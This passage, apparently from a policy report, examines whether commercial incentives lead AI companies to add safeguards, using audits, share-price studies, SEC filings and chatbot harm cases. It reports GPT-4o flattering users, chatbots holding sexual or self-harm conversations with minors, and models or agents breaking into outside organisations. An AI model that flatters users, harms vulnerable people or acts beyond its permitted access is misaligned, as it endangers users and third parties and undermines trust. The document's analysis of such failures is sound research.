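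Actionable Auditing also tested two companies that Gender Shades hadn't named. Amazon's product misclassified the gender of 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and 8.7 per cent of people overall. The figures for Kairos, a smaller facial-recognition company, were 22.5 and 6.6 per cent. All five companies sold in the same market in the same year and could have read the published audit, so general progress in the technology doesn't easily explain why the named companies did better.

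Raji and Buolamwini's audit is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on how AI companies respond to exposure, but it falls well short of one. They had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those two may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The audit covered only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, and could in principle have tuned their products to that test.

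A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), answers some of these doubts. It used a new set of photographs, CelebSET, and compared each product's error rates for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. For gender classification, the gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. Microsoft's improvement evidently wasn't confined to the original photographs. Amazon's result is even more informative, because the company had by then been publicly audited itself and had released an updated product afterwards. The gap at Clarifai, which also sells image-recognition software, was 19.1 points, similar to those in the first audit. The two sets of photographs may differ in difficulty, so the figures from different years aren't directly comparable, but the difference between companies on the same photographs is large.

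No law required these repairs, so they are some of the best evidence that companies can correct themselves without one. But it was researchers, not customers, who found the fault, measured it and published it with the companies' names. This was similar to the American disclosure rule that made mining companies publish an inspector's findings. The companies may have feared lost sales, embarrassment among their own staff or future regulation, and the error rates can't be used to distinguish these motives.

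The face-analysis fix also suited the companies' commercial interests unusually well, because a program that recognises more faces correctly is a better product and drives no customers away. Many chatbot guardrails, by contrast, reduce a company's revenue. The audits are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to failures that annoy or embarrass customers than of whether they add safeguards that customers would pay to avoid.

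Even here, the companies fixed a narrow problem. Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks that auditors test. A developer that treats incidents the same way would fix the publicized failure but not related ones.

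## What incidents cost the companies

The makers of face-analysis software repaired a fault that also made their products worse, so they had an obvious commercial reason to act. The market view depends on a more general claim, that harm usually costs a company enough to make prevention worthwhile. The $200 million incident cost in the worked example was invented. Researchers have looked for real costs, mostly in share prices and in the reports that listed companies must file. Both sources provide little information about OpenAI and Anthropic, because their shares weren't trading on a stock exchange when their best-known incidents happened.

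### Share prices after an incident

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. Researchers predict the share's return on the day of the news from its past returns and the whole market's movement that day, then subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is called the abnormal return. They usually add it up over several days in case the news leaked early or investors were slow to react.

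Suppose a company worth $10 billion has shares that usually move one and a half times as much as the market. A newspaper reports that its chatbot gave dangerous advice, and that day the market rises by 1 per cent while the shares fall by 0.5 per cent. Without the news they should have risen by 1.5 per cent, so the abnormal return is −2 per cent and the news cost shareholders about $200 million.

This figure covers only what investors expect the company to lose. They may expect lost customers, lawsuits or fines, but the share price doesn't show which. Harm to outsiders is included only if investors think the company will have to pay for it.

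In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) applied the method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value on average, and they lost more after recent failures than after earlier ones. Failures of accuracy lowered share prices most, followed by failures of safety, then privacy, then fairness. This is roughly the order one would expect if investors care mainly about harm to buyers, because an inaccurate product lets down the people who pay for it, while someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program is rarely its customer.

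Small firms' shares fell further than large firms', probably in part because the same loss is a larger share of a small firm's value. A failure that costs $50 million takes 5 per cent off a company worth $1 billion, but only 0.005 per cent off one worth $1 trillion. Small firms may also have less income from other products to sustain them after one fails. This difference weakens the case that commercial incentives make AI companies add safeguards, because several of the leading AI developers are among the largest companies in the world.

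*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average short-term loss of 21.04 per cent. But the study covered only five American firms, so one very large loss could account for much of the average. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13 per cent over three days, which suggests that investors mostly blamed the firms involved.

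Such spillovers can distort the method's results. The economic consultancy Brattle, in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), warns that news about one AI company may move the index that researchers use for comparison. If a developer's shares fall by 5 per cent and the same news pulls the index down by 2 per cent, a researcher who expects the shares to move one-for-one with the index will record a loss of only 3 per cent.

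### What cyberattacks add

Researchers have studied cyberattacks for much longer than AI failures, and their results have become less certain as their statistical methods have improved. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues examined incidents between 2012 and 2022 in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint with funding from Switzerland's Cyber-Defence Campus. The companies' shares fell by about 0.89 per cent on average, a drop that was very unlikely to be due to chance by the usual statistical test.

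The usual test for whether share prices fall after a cyber incident treats each incident as a separate piece of evidence. But companies that suffer cyberattacks tend to be similar, so their shares often rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the attacks. Share prices also swing more widely around an incident, which makes a large fall less surprising. After Maréchal and colleagues corrected for both problems, the best estimate was still an average loss, but it was no longer statistically significant, meaning that they couldn't rule out an average loss of zero.

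Data breaches cost shareholders 1.3 per cent on average, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at healthcare companies cost 5.2 per cent. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a company's files and demand payment, had no detectable effect. American states require companies to notify the victims of a data breach, who can then sue or take their business elsewhere. Someone misled by a fake video may never find out which company's system made it. AI incidents that resemble data breaches will therefore probably cost companies more than those that don't.

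Maréchal and colleagues also cite an analysis by Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents. The median cost was only $170,000, about what a firm typically spends on IT security in a year, but a few very expensive incidents raised the average to $6 million. A company that has had only cheap incidents may see no reason to spend more on prevention, and it could be right if it counts only its own costs.

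In *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, Block (2025) studied 54 reports that companies had filed because they considered a cyber incident important to investors. From the day before the report to five trading days after it, the companies' shares fell by 3.07 per cent on average. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49 per cent, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43 per cent. Block used raw returns and didn't subtract the movement of the market, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between small and large companies agrees with what Song and colleagues found for AI.

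One result supports the market view, which predicts that an incident will lead to spending on safeguards and that investors will reward that spending. According to Maréchal and colleagues, Jensen and Paine studied American local governments that had suffered ransomware attacks. Over the next two years, the governments spent more on IT and their bond yields fell, so lenders apparently regarded them as safer. But local governments face less competition than companies do, because their residents can't quickly switch to a cheaper rival.

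### What investors expect before anything goes wrong

If investors marked down careless companies in advance, those companies would have a reason to add safeguards before anyone was hurt. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, tested whether investors did this around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made many investors think seriously about AI for the first time. They compared companies by their earlier environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, a rough measure of how well each company managed risks such as leaks of personal data.

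Over about two weeks, shares in the worst-rated fifth of companies did 2.9 per cent worse than expected, and those in the best-rated fifth did about 1 per cent better. The gap of roughly 4 percentage points came mainly from companies with high exposure to AI, and from the social part of the ratings, especially privacy and data security. Analysts didn't lower their profit forecasts for the badly rated companies, but the price of insuring against a large fall in their shares rose, which suggests that investors had become more worried about rare disasters. The same pattern appeared again in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

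Ceccarelli and Wang deliberately left out technology firms, so their results cover companies that adopt AI, such as banks and insurers, but not the developers that build it. Worried shareholders could still affect developers indirectly if they led adopters to choose AI suppliers based on safety, but the study doesn't test whether this happens.

Their explanation also implies a limit to this kind of pressure. They assume that the chance of a damaging event is

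p = p₀ + ηz(1 − s)²,

where p₀ is the chance that remains whatever the company does, z is how heavily it uses AI, s is the quality of its risk management from 0 to 1, and η sets how much the two matter. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 removes three-quarters of the avoidable risk, and going the rest of the way removes only the last quarter. The share prices fit this. The worst-rated fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, but above the middle the differences were small and not statistically significant. Investors punished the worst companies and gave the others little reward for being excellent, which is close to the attitude in Harris's story about the bear.

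The later returns are harder to interpret. During 2023 and 2024, someone who bought the worst-rated companies with high AI exposure and bet against the best-rated ones would have made about 55 per cent. Ceccarelli and Wang see this as payment for bearing the risk of a disaster, which would mean that careless companies face a lasting cost because they have to offer investors a higher return. But the shares may simply have recovered after investors overreacted in 2022, in which case the cost was temporary.

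In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the type of AI risk they covered, then tested whether shares that were more sensitive to each type of news earned higher returns, as they should if investors want compensation for the risk. Of the four types with enough coverage to test, only misinformation was reliably linked to higher returns, by 0.49 to 0.57 per cent a month. The other three were privacy and security, malicious use, and economic or environmental harm.

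Even the misinformation result seems to be mostly about government. The articles Shen read behind the largest peaks were mainly about policy, including the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary commitments. This fits the view that much of the incentive comes from law, though it depends on her reading of the peaks. The test also can't detect the cost of a scandal at a single company. Investors who own many different shares can ignore that kind of risk, so they don't need a higher return for it, even if the scandal ruins the company.

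### Which harms reach company filings

Companies with shares listed in the United States must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can be liable if they mislead investors. Many economists and lawyers have expected companies to eventually report the harm they do to other people, because it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost revenue.

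Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested this expectation in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether those reports disclosed the incident's type of risk.

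In 950 cases, or half, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in the remaining seven only before. These proportions differ widely between kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Never disclosed, all years | Never disclosed, earlier incidents | Never disclosed, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
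| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 33% | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society | 203 | 60% | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 169 | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings had warned about. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet's filings disclosed no matching risk.

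Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 62 per cent of system failures and 1 per cent of harms to society. Companies write more about system failures, but that explains only part of the gap. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, the expected figures were 54 and 29 per cent. The gap also appears within individual companies. Microsoft, for example, had disclosed the risk beforehand for 60 per cent of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

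The most natural explanation is that a harm appears in the filings when someone can make the company pay for it. A customer whose software breaks can demand a refund, and a person whose data leaks may have a legal claim, but no particular person can sue over a less trustworthy news environment. Fraud fits this explanation. It costs a lot of money, yet 42 per cent of fraud incidents were missing from the filings. When a criminal runs a deepfake advertisement on Facebook, the victim loses the money, and American law largely shields the platform from liability.

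However, Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures, not costs. A harm may be missing from a company's disclosures because it cost the company nothing, because it cost too little to matter to investors in a company of that size, or because the company left the cost out. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. Some of those 150 incidents injured its own workers, but one injury is a tiny expense for Amazon. The researchers think harms to society are probably missing because they cost companies little. The contrast with privacy and discrimination supports this explanation, but their data can't prove it.

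The table also shows that the omissions aren't permanent. Companies almost never disclosed the risk behind discriminatory or toxic output before 2024, but nearly always have since. The change followed ChatGPT's release and coincided with new European rules and an American executive order, so it can't be attributed to any one of them. Some of the new disclosures may also be boilerplate. The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. Reputational damage is the AI risk they mention most often, at 38 per cent of companies, according to the National Law Review.

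These warnings rarely change after an incident. Only 23 incidents, about 1 per cent, led a company to revise its warning in a way specific to the incident, and companies themselves reported just 33. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, got a similar result with different methods. They looked for 307 incidents at 21 companies in the following year's filings. The companies named four of the incidents and reported a legal consequence of three more. More severe incidents were not detectably more likely to appear, but seven cases are too few to establish whether severity matters.

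A few incidents were very expensive. Zillow, which had used an algorithm to help price the houses it bought, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with Cruise, its self-driving car business. An incident can clearly cost a company enough to justify a large safeguard. But Zillow's algorithm mostly harmed Zillow, so that case is weak evidence of how companies respond to harm to others.

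Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang in the management magazine *Global Focus*, which found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved. Perhaps investors had already lowered the price when they read the warning, in which case the company's loss simply came earlier. Company size could also explain part of the result. Eight companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, had disclosed the relevant risk before 54 per cent of their incidents, compared with 17 per cent for the other 137, and big companies' shares tend to fall less anyway. If the warning does reduce the fall, a company could protect its share price with a general sentence in its annual report, which costs much less than a guardrail.

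### Developers without a share price

Allmendinger and colleagues had to leave out companies that don't file with the SEC. This is a serious gap because they link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic is also among the private companies linked to the most incidents. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues blame 2012 changes to American law that let large private firms avoid public reporting. They propose reversing those changes and adding a dedicated item for AI incidents to the form on which companies report important events.

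For now, outsiders mostly have to rely on revenue to judge what incidents cost. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 targets. At the end of July 2026, it disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the company's revenue at $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, an increase of 47 per cent. Second-quarter revenue was more than double the first quarter's, which must have been about $4.7 billion because Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year.

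Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that the growth could hide a large loss from the incidents. Suppose the July disclosure drove away 3 per cent of third-quarter revenue. Without the disclosure, Anthropic would have earned about $17.5 billion and grown by 51 per cent instead of 47. The incident would have cost over $500 million in one quarter, more than twice the figure in the worked example, and nobody could see the loss in the published totals. Some costs also arrive late, because lawsuits take years and a business customer may need months to replace a model.

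The slower growth in the third quarter doesn't show that the incidents were expensive either. Zvi Mowshowitz attributes it to customers' dislike of several Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI, Anthropic's data-retention rule and possibly the time of year. The retention rule, the only safety-related item on his list, was a safeguard that customers disliked. He also thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. This is one commentator's reading, but it gives no sign that business customers moved away from whichever developer had the worst incident.

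There is better evidence that customers leave after cyberattacks. Maréchal and colleagues cite Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found that banks lost deposits after data breaches and that sales fell sharply at other breached companies. A bank's customers know that their own data was at risk and can open an account elsewhere. When an AI developer's agents attack someone else, many of the developer's customers have no comparable reason to leave.

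Anthropic has warned investors about such losses, and its risk factors include Dario Amodei's reputation, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Unlike most of the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, Anthropic also gives real examples. It names the 2025 hacking campaign, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and cites the recent cybersecurity incidents to illustrate what autonomous AI can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company selling shares for the first time has a strong legal reason to be thorough, so Anthropic's later reports may be less specific.

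Anthropic's finances make losing customers especially dangerous. Most of its revenue depends on how much people use its models, so customers can cut their spending without cancelling. Many of its costs are fixed, and by the end of September 2026 it had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing. Anthropic therefore has a powerful reason to avoid any scandal or guardrail that would drive customers away, and a guardrail's effect on sales may be easier to predict than a scandal's.

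### Insurance and the largest losses

Insurers could in principle price these risks. But Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be so large that it couldn't obtain insurance, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It also warned that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient" for smaller incidents.

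An uninsured developer still has its own reason to avoid losses, but it doesn't face whatever pressure an insurer's checks and premiums would have added.

In the earlier calculation, a company with $200 billion to lose skipped a $20 million guardrail against a one-in-10,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage. The result can change for a larger developer. Media estimates have valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If such a disaster would cost its owners the full $1 trillion, the guardrail would save them $60 million a year, so they should want it. A very high valuation can therefore make a developer more careful, provided its managers take the one-in-10,000 chance seriously.

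It would do much less for the victims. Most of that valuation reflects expected profits, which the disaster might destroy, and a court couldn't then use them to compensate anyone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, roughly 13 per cent of the damage in this example.

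## Chatbots and harm to vulnerable users

Unlike business buyers, individual chatbot users can't do much testing beforehand, and they may not notice that the conversations are harming them. Many users are children, and others are lonely or mentally ill. The long, intimate conversations that can hurt them also keep them subscribed, so a company that adds a guardrail to cut those conversations short may lose its most devoted customers. If companies add safeguards here solely to win or keep customers' money, they would probably do so for the same reason in almost any other market.

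Six cases between 2023 and 2026 have enough public dates to compare when a company learned of a problem with when it acted. All six became notorious, so they can't show how often companies respond to harm that stays out of the news.

### Companion apps

Luka, an American company, sells an app called Replika that gives each user an artificial companion to talk to. In early 2023, a subscription of about $70 a year also unlocked romantic and erotic role-play. By January of that year, users were complaining publicly that their companions made sexual advances they hadn't asked for. In early February, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, because the app had no working age check and could harm children and emotionally fragile adults. Within days, erotic role-play had stopped working for users in Italy and elsewhere.

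Luka could have obeyed the order by blocking Italian users. It may have feared that other regulators would follow, or it may already have planned the change because of the complaints. Whatever the reason, its paying customers didn't reward the change. Many described losing the feature as a bereavement, and moderators of a large user forum posted links to suicide helplines. In late March, less than two months after removing the feature, Luka restored it for people who had joined before 1 February. The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and found that its age checks were still inadequate.

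The users' distress also suggests that withdrawing a feature may not always be the cautious choice. If a company lets people form an attachment and then suddenly ends it, it can hurt the people it means to protect.

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them written by other users. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, eight months earlier. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, KPUG reports. As the lawsuit became public, Character.AI announced a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide helpline, a reminder after an hour of use, and changes to make its models less likely to give minors suggestive answers. In December it was sued again over a chatbot that allegedly told a teenager it was okay to kill his parents for limiting his screen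 time. TechSpot's *44 attorneys general warn AI firms* also describes this case. Within days of that lawsuit, the company announced a separate model for teenagers.

These changes still let teenagers use the service, and outside testers thought the changes were inadequate. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, worked with experts from Stanford's medical school to test Character.AI, Replika and a similar app called Nomi. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (April 2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use these apps.

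Character.AI waited until October 2025 to announce a ban on open-ended conversations between minors and its characters, which took effect in late November. By then it faced more lawsuits, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information about how its chatbots affected children, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Because these pressures coincided, the timing can't show which mattered most. The ban was also fairly affordable because minors made up less than 10 per cent of users, according to the chief executive, Karandeep Anand.

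### The flattering update and the users who missed the old model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version praised almost anything users told it. Some users posted examples in which it congratulated a person for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. It had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new reward weakened the older ones that had held sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of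 the positive test results and user feedback, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to let such problems block future launches, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

This episode supports the market view better than any other here. Users noticed the fault and complained, and OpenAI fixed it within days, without a lawsuit or pressure from a regulator. The fault was obvious and made the product look ridiculous, which helped. But the commercial evidence had favoured releasing the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reported that people who tried the flattering version were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day.

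When OpenAI withdrew the update, it restored the previous version of GPT-4o, to which some users were already attached. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. These messages are unusually direct evidence of motive, though they reached the public through employees who chose what to pass on.

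OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. By then, as eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* describes, ChatGPT was also the subject of several lawsuits alleging that it had contributed to suicide and psychosis. Low usage meant that OpenAI had less to lose by retiring the model, and the lawsuits made it riskier to keep.

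OpenAI also reversed its plan for adult content. In September 2025, Altman promised stricter rules for teenagers and more freedom for adults, including flirtatious conversation, according to Antena 3's *OpenAI schimbă modul în care ChatGPT interacționează cu minorii*. In October he said that adults who had verified their age would be able to get erotica from December. OpenAI postponed the launch twice, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one stage mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. No law forced OpenAI to drop the plan, which supports the view that staff and investors can restrain a company. The case also shows how much a safeguard for children can depend on a classifier that customers can't check.

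### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He sent it up to 650 messages a day. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no one had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

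If the parents are right about the flags, OpenAI's software had detected the danger months before the lawsuit, though employees may not have known. OpenAI knew of a more general problem by early August, after researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as teenagers and obtained dangerous advice from ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that its work was ongoing but didn't say how quickly it would fix the faults, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*.

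OpenAI responded much faster to the lawsuit. It soon acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short conversations and could fail in long ones, and it launched parental controls about five weeks after the parents sued. Parents who linked their account to their child's could block use at certain hours, turn off image generation and receive an alert if the child seemed to be considering self-harm. OpenAI said it was responding to growing pressure over child safety, according to News' *ChatGPT rolls out parental controls* (2025). It announced the measures shortly before a Senate hearing on chatbots, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason for them.

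Parental controls don't protect a child whose parents haven't linked an account, or who claims to be an adult, so in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour. It told Better Internet for Kids, a European online-safety programme, that it would apply the under-18 version whenever it wasn't confident of someone's age. This has a commercial cost, because some adults will get the restricted version and have to prove their age. Altman acknowledged that the system also gives adults less privacy and said he thought it was worth it.

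In August 2026 OpenAI bundled these protections into a teenage version of its product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised extra alerts about eating disorders, reminders to take breaks, and a chatbot that wouldn't encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. It devoted even more space to homework help. A teenage version can both protect children and attract them, and parents who trust it may allow an account they would otherwise have forbidden.

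### Meta's rules for talking to children

Meta has put its chatbots into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, which many teenagers use. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chatbots held sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. One used the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena and described a sexual encounter to a user posing as a 14-year-old girl. The next month 28 state attorneys general asked Meta whether it had deliberately removed safeguards to allow sexual role-play and whether it would end the role-play, according to The Roanoke Star's *AG Miyares Urges Meta to Protect Children from AI Exploitation Risks* (2025).

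In August Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which permitted romantic or flirtatious exchanges with children. According to TechSpot, Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Later that month 44 attorneys general warned Meta and eleven other companies that they would hold them accountable for harm to children. Meta then said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

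Unlike the company in the worked example, Meta can't have learned much from the incident about the danger of its product, since its own staff had written and approved the rules. It did learn that other people now knew about the rules. The speed of its retreat doesn't show whether it feared losing users, losing advertisers, being sued or facing new laws.

The new restrictions didn't make its chatbots reliable for teenagers in distress. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), published in November, tested Meta AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All four companies had improved how their chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide, but Common Sense Media found systematic failures with conditions that receive much less publicity, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis.

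### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for content about violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle's *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police*. OpenAI decided not to, and said in a letter to Canada's AI minister that it hadn't seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral. After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened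 a second account, as eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports.

Banning one user costs OpenAI almost nothing, and a report to the police wouldn't have cost much more, so lost revenue is unlikely to explain why OpenAI didn't make one. A better explanation is that the people at risk were third parties and nobody had made OpenAI responsible for warning them. Privacy was also a legitimate concern. Many people write about violence in stories, in anger or out of curiosity, and a mistaken report could bring armed police to an innocent person's door.

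The press reported the June decision about ten days after the killings. Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives the following Tuesday and called the meeting disappointing. That Thursday, OpenAI said it had changed its rules and would now refer the same account to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Altman later apologised. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

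OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, explains the new approach. Software scans for signs of violence, trained staff read what it flags, and a smaller group assesses the risk in the most worrying cases against set criteria. OpenAI still refers only imminent and credible threats, but it no longer expects a user to have spelled out the target, means and timing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI restringirá lo que ChatGPT responde a adolescentes sobre armas* (2026), OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the authorities in the third quarter of 2026 and says that some helped to stop violent plans. That is roughly one report per five million users, since more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. Outsiders can't judge from this number whether the threshold is now right, because they don't know how many reports were mistaken or how many dangerous users OpenAI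 missed.

### Who pushed, and in which direction

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | When the company knew | When the public knew | What changed | Immediate trigger | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play | January 2023 or earlier | January 2023 | Luka removed it in February 2023 | Italian regulator's order | Luka restored it for existing users in March 2023 |
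| Character.AI and minors | October 2024 at the latest | October 2024 | Warnings and a teen model in 2024, then a ban on open-ended chat in November 2025 | Lawsuits at first, then regulators and new laws too | Common Sense Media judged the 2024 version unsafe for minors |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Before release in April 2025, as testers' doubts | Within days | OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 | Users' complaints | Users won back the earlier GPT-4o in August 2025, and OpenAI retired it in February 2026 |
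| Adam Raine | Before April 2025, his parents allege | August 2025 | Parental controls in September 2025, age prediction in January 2026, a teen version in August 2026 | Lawsuit | Tests in 2026 produced few alerts to parents |
| Meta's chatbot rules | When its staff approved them | April 2025 for the chats, August 2025 for the rules | Meta deleted the passages and restricted teenagers' chats | Questions from Reuters | Common Sense Media still found failures in November 2025 |
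| Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 | February 2026 | Broader criteria for telling the police | Press reports and pressure from Canada's government | OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in one quarter |

Customer complaints were the main trigger for a company's response only in the case of the sycophantic update. In two other cases, customers opposed changes the companies had made, and Luka and OpenAI each gave paying users back what they had lost, as the competition view predicts. However, neither company restored everything for everyone.

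The dates also suggest that companies responded more to publicity than to what they already knew. OpenAI did not change its referral rules for eight months after it banned the Tumbler Ridge account, as far as outsiders can tell, then announced new ones within a week of the press reports. Meta had known its own rules all along. But well-known cases will tend to give this impression, because a table like this one omits faults that companies fix quietly. Publicity also reaches parents, who can delete an app, so some of the pressure that followed it may have been commercial.

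### Testing the teenage version of ChatGPT

OpenAI's protections for teenagers have had more outside testing than any other safeguard in these cases. In October 2025, a few weeks after parental controls appeared, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT's guardrails had improved but still rated it a high risk for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports the results of a much larger test a year later, in which testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August 2026 launch and half afterwards. They had registered most of the accounts to teenagers.

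To check the alerts, the testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. They spent between five minutes and an hour on each, posing as a teenager who talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. No parent received an alert. The longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, although OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour. The two after the launch arrived within the hour, but neither included the time of the conversation, and no more followed as the conversations continued. The delays were therefore found mainly in the older system, while the newer one sent alerts on time but rarely.

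OpenAI objected that alerts can't arrive until two accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it added this to its help pages after seeing a draft. Some of the new accounts were still within those three hours, so the lack of alerts is weaker evidence than it first seems. OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical fault may have delayed messages (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Neither reply fully explains why accounts past the waiting period produced no alerts. A parent who links accounts because of a crisis that evening would also want to know about the wait in advance.

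The testers then looked at what ChatGPT told the teenagers themselves. Three child psychiatrists had chosen 201 prompts that called for a referral to a source of help.

| Share of replies that | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these resources or a general medical one | 77% | 74% |
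| Suggested a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

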